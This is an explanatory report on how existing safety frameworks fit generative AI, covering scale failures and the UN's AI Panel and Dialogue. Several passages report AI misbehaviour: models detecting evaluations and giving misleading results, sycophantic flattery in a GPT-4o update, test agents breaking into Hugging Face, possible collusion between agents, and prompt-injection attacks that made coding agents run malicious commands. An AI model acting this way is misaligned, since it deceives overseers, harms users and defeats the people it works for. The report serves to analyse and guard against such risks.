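# Existing safety frameworks, generative AI and the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance

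## What a safety framework is and what the UN has set up for AI

A safety framework is a set of rules or procedures for finding, assessing and reducing hazards, and for checking that the reduction worked. Airlines, hospitals, food producers and nuclear operators work under such frameworks, some many decades old. Engineers and officials wrote most of them for things with a fixed function, a known operator and a limited area of harm. Generative AI, which produces text, images, code or actions in response to open-ended instructions, fits that description badly, and governments now have to work out which of the existing rules work for it.

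In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly, which includes all 193 member states, created two bodies for AI. Neither can make rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Panel) has 40 expert members. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and civil society groups that first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026.

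### The steps of a safety framework

A hazard is something that can cause harm. For a gas boiler in a family home, the hazard is carbon monoxide, a colourless, odourless gas that forms when a flame gets too little air. The manufacturer's engineers first list the ways the gas could reach people, such as a blocked flue, a perished seal or a failed fan. For each one they estimate the risk, which combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Poisoning from a sound boiler is rare, but it can kill a whole family overnight, so the engineers will spend a good deal to prevent it. They seal the burner off from the room and add a sensor that shuts the gas valve, and the owner puts an alarm on the wall. An installer then measures the flue gases to verify that these safeguards work, and repeats the test later. If somebody dies anyway, investigators trace the cause. If they find a design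 fault, the manufacturer recalls every boiler of that type, and the committee responsible for the relevant standard revises it.

Most frameworks contain these steps in some form, though industries name them differently: find the hazard, estimate the risk, reduce it, verify, and learn from failure. A weak early step undermines the later ones, because people can't estimate the risk of a hazard they haven't identified. In the reduction step, the sensor in the boiler and the alarm on the wall count as two safeguards only if they fail independently. If both contain the same faulty chip, they can fail together. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several supposedly separate safeguards fail for the same reason.

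Boilers are an easy case, though. A boiler only heats water, so its designers can list nearly everything that may go wrong. Everyone knows who installed it and who owns it, and a leak harms only one house.

In the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Qinghua Lu, an expert in AI engineering who sits on the Panel, noted that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity all use incident reporting, independent scrutiny and layered safeguards. Lu warned that these practices may not be enough as AI systems become more capable, more autonomous and harder to monitor. Each practice rests on its own assumptions about what it keeps safe, so the warning has to be assessed separately for each one.

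### Law, soft law and technical standards

Binding law comes from states. Governments negotiate and ratify treaties, parliaments pass statutes, and in the European Union the Parliament and the Council of member governments adopt regulations such as the AI Act. A court or a regulator can punish a company that breaks a statute. A treaty usually binds only the states that join it, and applies to companies through those states' national laws.

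Lawyers use the term soft law for texts that set an expectation without a legal penalty, such as declarations, codes of conduct, company pledges and most General Assembly resolutions. The Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence, which UNESCO's member states adopted in 2021, is soft law. Governments agree to soft law more readily than to treaties because breaking it has lighter consequences. Legislators still copy from it, and critics can cite a government's endorsement of a text when that government fails to follow it.

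Technical standards specify what an engineer should measure and how. Expert committees write them, and companies supply many of the experts. The main international publishers are the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), the International Telecommunication Union (ITU, a UN agency) and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE, a professional association). A standard is voluntary unless a law, an insurer or a customer requires it. For the boiler, the statute requires a safe appliance, and the standard sets the maximum carbon monoxide reading.

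The number of AI standards has grown faster than agreement on what their terms mean. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of the UN Secretary-General's expert High-level Advisory Body on AI, traces a rise from 3 AI-related standards in 2018 to 117 by June 2024. It also found no agreed definitions for basic terms such as fairness, safety and transparency. Two products can therefore each meet a "safety" standard even though the assessors checked quite different things.

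All these standards are AI-specific instruments, meaning laws, treaties, standards, codes or commitments written for AI. Product liability law, human rights treaties and ordinary methods of hazard analysis are older and more general, and many of them apply to AI without mentioning it.

### Models, agents and the chain from developer to user

The Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes AI systems as machines that infer from their inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, content, recommendations or actions. Older systems mostly had one task, such as reading a breast scan, whereas a general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, and many products run on it. Developers train these models on very large collections of human text, images and code.

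Generative AI and general-purpose models overlap, but a program that only composes background music is generative and has one purpose. Large chatbots are both generative and general-purpose, which causes most of the difficulty for safety frameworks because developers cannot list the uses in advance. The Panel gives an example from healthcare. Clinics use general-purpose AI to condense and arrange facts that staff already have, which cuts the time staff spend on paperwork. About one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concern health or wellness, and some users want a diagnosis. The technology is the same, but an error in a diagnosis can do far more damage than an error in paperwork.

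An AI agent plans and uses tools to take actions with little human supervision. When someone asks about a holiday, a chatbot writes an itinerary, while an agent opens the airline's website, picks a flight and pays. A chatbot's wrong answer does harm only if somebody acts on it, but an agent can act on its own mistakes unless the people who set it up require a human check.

More than one organisation is usually involved in bringing an AI model to its users. The developer trains the model, and a deployer builds it into a product or service. For example, a software firm might pay for access to a model, add its own instructions and sell clinics an assistant for writing up consultations. The firm is the deployer, and the doctor who dictates to the assistant is the user. The patient has none of these roles but bears most of the harm if the notes are wrong.

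Each party in this chain has only part of the knowledge and control. The developer knows how it trained the model but has never seen the clinic. The software firm knows the clinic but cannot retrain the model, and the doctor sees only the finished note. If the developer has published the model for anyone to download, it cannot recall the copies. Failure at scale means that a single fault can harm many people or institutions that have nothing else in common, because thousands of deployers may build on one model.

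### How the UN bodies came about

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, convened the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 for twelve months. According to the UN, it had 39 members from 33 countries, who served in a personal capacity. The body could only advise the Secretary-General. In its final report of September 2024, it looked at seven AI initiatives outside the UN, including the principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, and the declaration from the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. It found that seven countries had joined all of these initiatives and 118 had joined none.

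The UN High-level Advisory Body on AI made seven recommendations: a scientific panel, a policy dialogue, an exchange for AI standards, a network for building skills, a global fund, a framework for training data and a small AI office in the UN Secretariat. It wanted the dialogue to meet twice a year, and governments to use the meetings to voluntarily report serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of state agencies. It did not propose an inspectorate, but said AI might come to need monitoring, verification and enforcement if the risks grew more acute.

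States took up the panel and the dialogue almost at once. On 22 September 2024 the General Assembly adopted the Pact for the Future, a broad statement on international cooperation, with the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* as an annex. The Compact is soft law on digital technology in general, from internet access to data. In its fifth objective, which concerns AI, governments committed to establish the Panel and start the Dialogue. They also called on standards bodies to work together on compatible AI standards, which is much weaker than the exchange the Advisory Body had in mind. Each state carries out the Compact in line with its own policies, priorities and laws, and companies may choose to endorse it.

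The UN General Assembly set out the details in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) of the two bodies, which it adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. But when the Assembly appointed the Panel's members in February 2026, the United States asked for a recorded vote. The result was 117 in favour and 2 against (Paraguay and the United States), with 2 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*.

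### What the Panel may do

The Panel's members serve three-year terms as individuals, not as representatives of their governments. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, UN staff may not join, and every member must disclose conflicts of interest. The members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, as co-chairs. UN officials provide support but do not review or approve the findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel.

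Each year the Panel writes one summary report and presents it at the Dialogue. It may also publish thematic briefs when it thinks they are necessary, and its co-chairs may brief the General Assembly up to twice a year. The Preliminary Report came out on 1 July 2026, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027.

The resolution limits the Panel in two ways. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a rule that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change also follows. The AI Panel may tell governments, as it did in July, that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, but it may not tell them to license agents. It is also confined to "synthesizing and analysing existing research", and nothing in the resolution lets it inspect a model or demand a company's records. This second limit may be more restrictive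 for safety work, because developers hold much of the best evidence about their own systems and the Panel sees only what they choose to publish or share.

The thematic briefs let the Panel work faster than its yearly cycle. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The Panel published a brief on the incident on 21 September. According to the United Nations, the Panel raised the possibility in the brief that keeping AI safe is no longer only a question of how companies run themselves, but also one of security that countries share. The rule on recommendations allows the Panel to go little further than this.

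### What the Dialogue may do

The UN General Assembly set up the Dialogue as a platform to discuss cooperation and to share good practice and lessons learned, for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is one of seven topics. The others are:

- gaps in skills and computing capacity
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
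- the compatibility of different countries' approaches to governance
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

The Dialogue's mandate is narrower than the one the Advisory Body proposed. It provides for one meeting a year instead of two and omits the sharing of incidents, although a government could still raise an incident under "lessons learned".

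The Dialogue ends with a summary that its two co-chairs write on their own responsibility. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue presents this as deliberate, because every country can take part on an equal footing when there is no text to negotiate. *UN AI Governance*, a guide from Global Partners Digital, an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, notes that a summary nobody negotiated carries less political weight. Both points are fair, since a government that does not have to bargain over the wording has little reason to stay away but also little reason to act on the summary afterwards.

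The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of the Republic of Korea, must hold consultations among governments to "agree on common understandings" about priorities for governing AI. The result will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, which the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) dates to September 2027. At that review, the Assembly may decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue on their current terms.

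The resolution restricts both bodies to the "non-military domain", as the Compact did before it. The Assembly deals with military uses separately, beginning with a resolution of December 2024 described in *Artificial intelligence in the military domain*, by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA). The limit is clear enough for a guided missile but less clear for a general-purpose model, which may draft discharge letters for a hospital and supply plans for an army. Because the limit depends on what the model is used for, the Panel can study a fault that turns up in the hospital but not the effects of the same fault on the army.

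### Three questions for any framework

Whether an existing framework covers a generative AI system comes down to three questions, and it needs a yes to each of them.

A safety framework applies to a system only if the system falls within its scope, which rules usually define by product, sector or purpose. Boiler rules, for example, apply to appliances that burn gas to heat water, and these are easy to identify. A rule for products sold to diagnose disease may well not cover a chatbot that its developer sells for general use, even if many people describe their symptoms to it.

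A safety framework needs a method that can detect the failure. Measuring flue gas works because a boiler burns the same way whether or not the installer is in the room. But the Panel reported that leading AI systems are getting better at recognising when they are being tested, and at producing misleading results when they do. A method can also fail because it examines one product at a time when the fault lies in a model that many products share.

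A safety framework should bind someone able to act. A clinic can switch off its AI assistant, but only the developer can retrain the underlying model. Companies in the United States and China develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so a rule that reaches neither country leaves everyone else able only to stop using them. When the General Assembly voted on the Panel's members, the American representative called both new bodies a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. In September 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts. For now, any rule that binds American developers will have to come from American law, the law of a market they do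 not want to lose, or their own commitments.

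## How generative AI fails at scale

One fault in a general-purpose model can cause wide harm if the model has a huge number of users, if many institutions depend on it at once, if developers have trained the faulty behavior into every copy, or if the model runs an agent that acts before anyone can check its actions. The evidence for these four routes is uneven, ranging from court records and laboratory tests to warnings about events that have not happened.

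### Rare errors and a billion conversations

Suppose a chatbot gives one harmful answer in every 100,000 conversations. A doctor who saw 5,000 patients a year and erred at that rate would make such a mistake once in twenty years. Over a billion conversations, the same rate gives

1,000,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 10,000 harmful answers.

The Panel estimates that over a billion people use conversational AI every week. If each had one conversation a week, and one conversation in 100,000 produced a harmful answer, there would be 520,000 harmful answers a year. If only one in ten users acted on the bad advice, 52,000 people a year would still be exposed to harm. This error rate is hypothetical, and people might do worse with a search engine or with no advice at all. That comparison matters to anyone deciding whether to use a chatbot, but hospitals and regulators have to deal with the absolute number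 of cases.

Errors this rare are hard to find in advance. A tester who runs 10,000 realistic conversations has a 90% chance of seeing no harmful answer. The tester would need to run about 300,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

A low average can also hide a group of users who fare much worse. If 1% of the billion conversations take place in a language where the error rate is fifty times higher, those conversations produce 5,000 harmful answers and the rest produce 9,900. The overall rate rises only from 1 to about 1.5 per 100,000, but that 1% of conversations accounts for about a third of the harmful answers.

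Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, may be such a language. The Panel lists machine translations that turned smallpox into syphilis, gonorrhoea into diabetes, and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". *Viability of Machine Translation for Healthcare in Low-Resourced Languages* (Nigatu, Mehandru and colleagues, 2025), which examined translation errors in medical text, is the source of these examples. They are real outputs and plainly dangerous, but they do not show how often such errors occur in a working clinic or how many patients they have harmed.

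According to the Panel, chatbots used for therapy and companionship reach at least 24% of American adults, and studies "document harmful responses in 9% of interactions". The Panel gives no reference for the 9% figure, but it most likely comes from a paper cited just before, on how many people use chatbots this way. *Large Language Models as Mental Health Resources* (2025), by Rousmaniere, Zhang and colleagues, surveyed American adults with mental health conditions and found that about 9% of those who had turned to a model for support reported a harmful or inappropriate reply. If so, the figure is a share of users rather than of interactions.

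If that is the source, the 9% is a share of users, not interactions. If 100 people have 50 conversations each, harm in 9% of interactions would mean 450 bad conversations, whereas nine people with one bad experience each would mean nine. Multiplying 9% by the number of conversations is therefore not a sound way to estimate how many were harmful. The survey figure could also be too low, because a user in distress may not recognise a harmful reply, especially an agreeable one.

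### Many institutions on one model

Now take 10,000 clinics, each with a probability of 0.01 of a serious AI failure in a given year. The expected number of failures is 10,000 × 0.01 = 100. That holds whether the clinics fail separately or together, because expected values simply add up. What changes is how far a given year can stray from 100:

Variance = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)r]

Here N is the number of clinics, p is the probability that a given clinic fails, and r is the correlation between the failures of any two. If r is 0, a failure at one clinic has no bearing on the others, and if r is 1, either all of them fail or none do. The part before the square bracket is the variance for independent clinics. The part inside grows with N − 1 because each clinic can fail together with that many others.

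If failures are independent, the variance is 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 99 and the standard deviation, its square root, is about 10, so most years would have between 80 and 120 failures. If r is 0.1, the variance is 99 × 1,000.9, or about 99,089, and the standard deviation is about 315.

| Correlation between any two clinics | Expected failures | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 |
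| 0.1 | 100 | 315 |
| 1 | 100 | 995 |

Since the number of failures cannot fall below zero, a standard deviation of 315 around an average of 100 means that quiet years are mixed with very bad ones. For example, a shared fault that disables about 1,090 clinics roughly one year in eleven, with no failures in the other ten, would fit these numbers. A health service with enough spare staff to cover 130 failing clinics would cope in nearly every year if failures were independent, but the shared fault would overwhelm it.

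Adding more clinics doesn't help. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation stays at about 315% of the expected number however many clinics join, whereas with a million independent clinics it shrinks to 1%. An inspector who visits clinics one at a time cannot tell the two situations apart, because each clinic has the same 1% risk in both. The same reasoning applies to common-cause failure among a single clinic's safeguards.

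The value of r for AI is unknown, but there are reasons to doubt that it is close to zero. The Panel reported that the three largest suppliers hold over 60% of the world market for access to foundation models through a programming interface, so the largest must hold at least a fifth. The cloud services that run the models are about as concentrated. A clinic that bought its record-keeping software and its appointment system from different firms may not know that both run on the same model.

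Choosing a different model helps less than one might expect, because models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the errors of more than 350 models on two public leaderboards and a CV-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked at random among three wrong options. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. The more accurate models made highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

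That last result is the worrying one because institutions tend to buy the accurate models. But the 60% cannot go straight into the formula as r, because it measures agreement between models that have both failed on an exam question, whereas r describes whether whole institutions fail in the same period. The study shows that models from different brands do not fail independently, but not how much that matters in a clinic or a bank.

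Financial regulators have gone furthest in treating this as a system-wide risk. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the financial authorities of 24 countries and jurisdictions. In October 2025, it pointed to generative AI's dependence on a few suppliers of specialised hardware, cloud infrastructure and pre-trained models (FSB, 2025). It proposed that supervisors track how critical each supplier is, how concentrated the market is and how easily a bank could switch suppliers.

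In August 2026, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey gave a sharper warning. He wrote in *FSB Chair's letter to G20 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors* (2026) that the most advanced models may be able to change "the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk" and so undermine confidence across the markets. He blamed part of the danger on "highly concentrated third-party service providers", a  passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm Over Frontier AI Risks*. He added that many countries have no system for managing the release of such models, Phoebe Seers reported for Reuters.

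The warning is mainly about attackers using AI against suppliers that many banks share, which is a different danger from many banks receiving the same wrong answer from the same model. The two have since been conflated in public debate. Paula Bogantes Zamora and Rebecca Finlay (2026), in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI*, described the letter as being about institutions that depend on "the same handful of AI models and cloud providers". The FSB's 2025 work better supports the point about models.

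Both FSB documents are forecasts. The closest precedent is the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, which did not involve AI. The security firm sent out a faulty software update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, stopping flights and hospital appointments in many countries. InvestmentNews' *Global finance leaders warned that AI poses systemic risk to markets* gives the losses as about $5.4 billion. The outage shows that a shared supplier can bring down thousands of institutions in a morning, and a supplier of AI models could plausibly do the same.

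The FSB's guidance for banks is fairly mild. *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation draft, contains 12 practices, the last of which covers suppliers and concentration. The FSB describes them as a menu, says they are not an international standard, and addresses them to each institution separately. A bank can avoid relying too heavily on one supplier, but it cannot see how many of its rivals have chosen the same one. Only a supervisor that collects this information from every bank could begin to estimate r.

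### Habits trained into every copy

Training can give every copy of a model the same fault. One example is sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user whether or not the user is right. Developers ask people to rate answers, people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, and training rewards the answers that get high ratings.

Systematic errors harm the same users repeatedly. A random error of one in 100,000 affects a different user each time, and that user will probably get a sound answer the next day. A sycophantic model, however, encourages a user's paranoid thoughts every day. Starting a new conversation to get a second opinion does not help, because the same model answers.

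In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the model began to praise bad ideas and validate users' anger and doubts. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signals that had kept flattery in check. The update did well in pre-release tests and in a trial with a small group of users. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy and released the update. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the rollout.

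Other developers' models are sycophantic too. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, including when the user described deceiving someone. In experiments, volunteers who had a single conversation with a flattering model became more convinced that they were right in a quarrel and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more, so customers may not push companies to make their models less sycophantic.

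The most serious claims concern suicide. The Panel recounts testimony to the US Congress by the mother of a 14-year-old boy who had become absorbed in a fantasy relationship with a chatbot. By her account, the chatbot stayed in character when he disclosed severe distress and did not suggest professional help. The boy's death and the messages are documented, but it is much harder to establish whether the chatbot's conduct caused the death. Families have sued several companies over that question. No one has a reliable count of such cases.

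Safety training can also fail to carry over from one language to another. The Panel reported that models give unsafe answers more readily in languages with little digital text than in English. It cited *All Languages Matter* (Wang, Tu and colleagues, 2024), which tested four models with a new set of questions covering 14 kinds of safety problem in 10 languages. All four gave more unsafe answers in the other languages than in English.

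Most of those languages were large ones such as Chinese, French and Spanish, so the study is better evidence of an advantage for English than of how small languages fare. The models it tested also date from 2023. The Panel notes more recent studies in which the gap between dominant and underrepresented languages is not narrowing, though this gap is in performance, which is not the same as safety. A country that relies on a developer's safety tests in English may badly misjudge how the model responds to its own citizens.

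A model's bias can be harder to spot when it has no obvious victim. A study of 37 countries that the Panel cites found that models rate countries with tighter media control more favourably, probably because their training data contain a good deal of state-approved text. No single answer would prompt a complaint. Any effect would be a slight shift in what a very large number of people believe.

### Agents that act before anyone can intervene

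The damage an agent can do before anyone stops it depends on how fast it works and how closely people watch it. If an agent takes one action a second and its owner needs ten minutes to notice a problem and stop it, the agent will have taken 600 actions by then. If 1,000 companies run the same agent and encounter the same fault in the same ten minutes, the total is 600,000 actions. Some of those actions, such as payments or file deletions, may be impossible to undo.

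A failure can come from text that an agent reads after the developer has released the model. In an attack called prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in a web page, a document or shared code. The agent reads them while working on an ordinary task and carries them out as if its owner had given them. One file containing such instructions in a popular code library could affect every agent that opens it, so the attacker does not have to break into each company separately.

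Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *"Your AI, My Shell"* by hiding 314 attacks in the kind of material that programmers' agents routinely read. In two widely used products, GitHub Copilot and Cursor, the agents ran the malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. The Panel cites this figure twice, once saying that attackers had achieved it. Those attackers were researchers, and 84% was the highest rate in any of their set-ups, not the average. The experiment shows that popular products had this weakness in 2025, but it does not measure how often criminals succeed, and both products have changed since.

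Real incidents have since occurred in other settings. In 2026, for example, AI agents broke into outside companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. Most of the wider scenarios remain projections. The Panel warns that agents from different companies may interfere with one another or even collude, and that testing one agent at a time cannot reveal this.

The Panel found that adding a human reviewer at every step, or at the end, does not automatically improve the outcome. A person who has to approve 600 actions will soon stop reading them. The Panel would rather reserve people for tasks that involve high uncertainty, ethical judgement or results that no machine can yet verify. The owner of a payment agent, for example, might set a spending limit and approve only the transfers above it. The limit works however fast the agent acts because it does not depend on someone paying attention.

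### Which harms people have counted

The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), separates risks that are "already materialising, with documented harms" from those that are uncertain but could be severe. Even for documented harms such as fraud and fake intimate images, the report found little systematic data on how common or serious they are.

The firmest numbers are on deliberate misuse, in areas where an organisation already existed to count cases. UNICEF estimates, in research the Panel cites, that 1.2 million children in 11 countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British hotline for reporting child abuse material, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. Researchers found 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries between July 2023 and July 2024.

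No comparable organization tracks wrong medical advice from chatbots, so the lack of a large recorded total is weak evidence that the problem is small and no evidence that it is large. The Panel acknowledges that existing studies measure effects at one point in time rather than cumulatively, and that most of the evidence comes from rich, English-speaking countries.

### Variety, quick updates and central fixes

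Wide use of one model also has advantages, but dividing clinics among several models would make the number of failures vary less. If the 10,000 clinics were split evenly among ten models, and failures correlated at 0.1 only between clinics using the same model, the standard deviation given by the formula would fall from 315 to about 100. The expected number of failures would stay at 100. In the pattern described earlier, a shared fault would then occur somewhere in about six years out of ten, but most health services would prefer this because each fault would cause failures at about 109 clinics instead of 1,090.

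The gain depends on the models being different enough. If clinics on different models still correlate at 0.05, because the models learned from much of the same text, the standard deviation only falls to about 234. But a clinic that moves from a careful supplier to one whose model fails twice as often doubles the risk to its own patients to make the national total steadier, and no clinic has much reason to do that by itself. A better argument for variety is that a tested fallback, such as a second model or a paper procedure, lets a clinic keep working when its main supplier fails.

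The strongest argument on the other side is that a developer can correct a model once on its own servers, and every customer gets the correction. If 1,000 hospitals discover that their doctors misread a certain scan, each has to retrain its own staff. A fault that causes 10,000 harmful answers a week produces about 4,300 if the developer fixes it after three days, and 520,000 if it lasts a year. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o in three days, largely because users complained loudly in public. A fault that only Tigrinya speakers notice might last much longer. Developers also cannot correct copies of a model that people have downloaded.

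AI is also speeding up repairs. The Panel reported that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025 and 423 in April 2026, after it started using advanced models to look for them. Banks and hospitals then have to install far more updates. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Bailey warned in the letter of trouble for firms whose testing and recovery procedures cannot keep up, and asked them to be able to rebuild critical systems from "bare metal", meaning machines with nothing installed.

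An update that reaches every user quickly can fix a fault or introduce one. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. The usual precaution is to release an update in stages. If a developer gives a new model to 1% of users first, a fault that causes one harmful answer in 100,000 produces about 100 harmful answers in the first week instead of 10,000. A hundred cases are enough to reveal a pattern if users can report them and the developer reads the reports before releasing the model to everyone else.

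## Hazard analysis and disaster-risk methods

A staged release reveals a fault only after it has harmed some of the first users. Engineers have spent decades developing ways to find hazards earlier, and governments have agreed on how to prepare for disasters that still happen. They designed these methods with boilers, chemical plants and floods in mind. Some parts work well for generative AI, but those that depend on counting failures mostly do not.

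### Guide 51 and the meaning of "safe"

Committees that write product standards take their basic vocabulary from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51. The guide is meant to keep concepts consistent across standards for different products, such as ladders and ovens.

ISO and IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable. Tolerable risk is the level that people accept in a given context, "based on the current values of society". A kitchen knife is safe under this definition, although knives cut thousands of people every year. ISO and IEC warn that the public often takes "safe" to mean protected from every hazard, and they prefer the label "protective helmet" to "safety helmet".

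The intended use of a product is the use its supplier describes or, if the supplier gives no description, the way people generally use such products. Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from predictable human behaviour. For example, dining chairs are meant for sitting, but designers know that people also stand on them to change light bulbs, so the chairs have to be strong enough for that.

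Guide 51 sets out a procedure:

1. Identify the likely users, including vulnerable ones such as children.
2. Identify the intended use and the foreseeable misuse.
3. Identify each hazard, from installation to disposal.
4. Estimate the risk to each group of users and judge whether it is tolerable.
5. If it is not, reduce the risk and assess it again.

Designers must reduce risk in a fixed order, first by changing the design, then by adding guards, and only then by writing warnings. For a boiler, sealing the burner off from the room is a design change, the gas sensor is a guard, and the page in the manual about blocked flues is a warning. Experience supports this order because a good design tends to stay effective, whereas guards break and people ignore manuals. A supplier must not substitute a warning for a guard it could have fitted.

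Guide 51 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, to property or to the environment. This definition covers harm from a model's bad medical advice, but not the harm a model does by rejecting job applicants because of their names.

### ISO 31000 and the risk management cycle

ISO 31000, last revised in 2018, is guidance for managing any type of risk in any organisation. Managers first decide what they are assessing and how much risk they will accept. They then identify risks, analyse how likely and how serious each one is, and compare it with the level they accept. They treat the risks that exceed that level, monitor the results and repeat the process. Throughout, they consult the people affected and keep records.

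A hospital could use this cycle for an AI assistant that writes up consultations, without its managers needing to know how the model works. They might decide that the notes must contain no more errors than typed ones, and identify a missing allergy as the worst likely error. They could treat that risk by having the doctor check the allergy line with the patient, then monitor it by auditing fifty notes a month.

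ISO 31000 defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and its weakness is that each organisation chooses its own objectives. A developer that mainly wants to grow could follow every step and still treat a lawsuit over an injury, rather than the injury itself, as the risk. The cycle has nevertheless become the template for AI. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza et al., 2026) notes that ISO/IEC 23894, the standard on managing AI risk, aligns with it.

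### IEC 61508 and safety integrity levels

IEC 61508 is narrower and applies to electrical, electronic and programmable systems that keep equipment safe, such as the automatic shutdown in a chemical plant. Engineers call this field functional safety, because people's safety depends on a system performing its function. According to VDE Verlag, a German technical publisher, the standard applies particularly where an industry has no safety standard of its own.

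Analysts work out how much the shutdown system must reduce the risk and assign it a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4. Each level has a range of permitted failure rates. Pepperl+Fuchs, a maker of industrial sensors, lists the ranges for functions that operate no more than once a year. A separate scale covers functions that operate more often or continuously.

| Level | Seldom-used function: chance of failure each time it is needed | Frequent or continuous function: dangerous failures per hour |
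|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 100,000 |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 1 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 billion to 1 in 100 million |

If pressure in a tank rises dangerously once a year and the shutdown system meets SIL 2, an accident can be expected once every 100 to 1,000 years.

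The middle column of this table is for a shutdown that operates once a year at most, so it does not apply to a chatbot service that handles a billion conversations a week. If it did, the hypothetical error rate used earlier, one harmful answer in 100,000 conversations, would fall at the very best end of SIL 4.

According to the software company itemis, the failure rates apply to random hardware failures, such as a relay wearing out. Faults in software or in a specification are systematic: they have a definite cause, recur whenever the same conditions do, and can be removed only by changing the design. Engineers had no failure rates for such faults even before AI, and IEC 61508 deals with them by requiring stricter development methods at each higher level. A chatbot's answers vary from one attempt to the next, but a factual error about a drug that it learned in training is a systematic fault.

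### How long a test would have to run

Suppose a developer nevertheless wants to show by testing that its system fails less than once in 100 million hours, the threshold for SIL 4 in continuous use. If failures occur at a constant rate λ per hour, the probability of seeing none in T hours is e^(−λT). For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a system failing at exactly the threshold rate would have only a 5% chance of passing:

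e^(−λT) = 0.05

T = −ln(0.05)/λ ≈ 3.0/0.00000001 = 300 million hours.

One machine would have to run for about 34,000 years, and a thousand machines running at once would need 34 years. A single failure raises the required total to about 474 million hours, or about 54,000 years for one machine. Engineers who need very low failure rates therefore rely heavily on simple designs and close review, and use tests as supporting evidence.

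A popular chatbot could reach 300 million hours of use in three weeks. If a billion people each have one six-minute conversation a week, that makes 100 million hours a week. But the calculation works only if somebody notices every failure, and a patient who takes a wrong dose at home seldom tells the developer. It also assumes a constant failure rate, but developers often replace their models, and people ask different questions in flu season. The test would also be run on members of the public who follow the chatbot's advice.

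Paying doctors to grade conversations would solve part of the problem. To rule out the earlier rate of one harmful answer in 100,000, they would have to grade about 300,000 randomly chosen conversations and find no harmful answer. At five minutes each, that is 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 14 doctors. A large company can afford this, but the result would hold only for one version of the model and one mix of languages and questions, and only if the doctors missed nothing.

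### Two safeguards with a shared fault

Combining safeguards is easier than perfecting one. If two safeguards each fail once in 1,000 demands and fail independently, both fail together once in a million demands (0.001 × 0.001). Confirming each safeguard's failure rate takes no more than a few thousand tests.

Now suppose that a tenth of each safeguard's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a power cut. Engineers call this fraction the beta factor, β, and write the probability p of a single failure as two parts:

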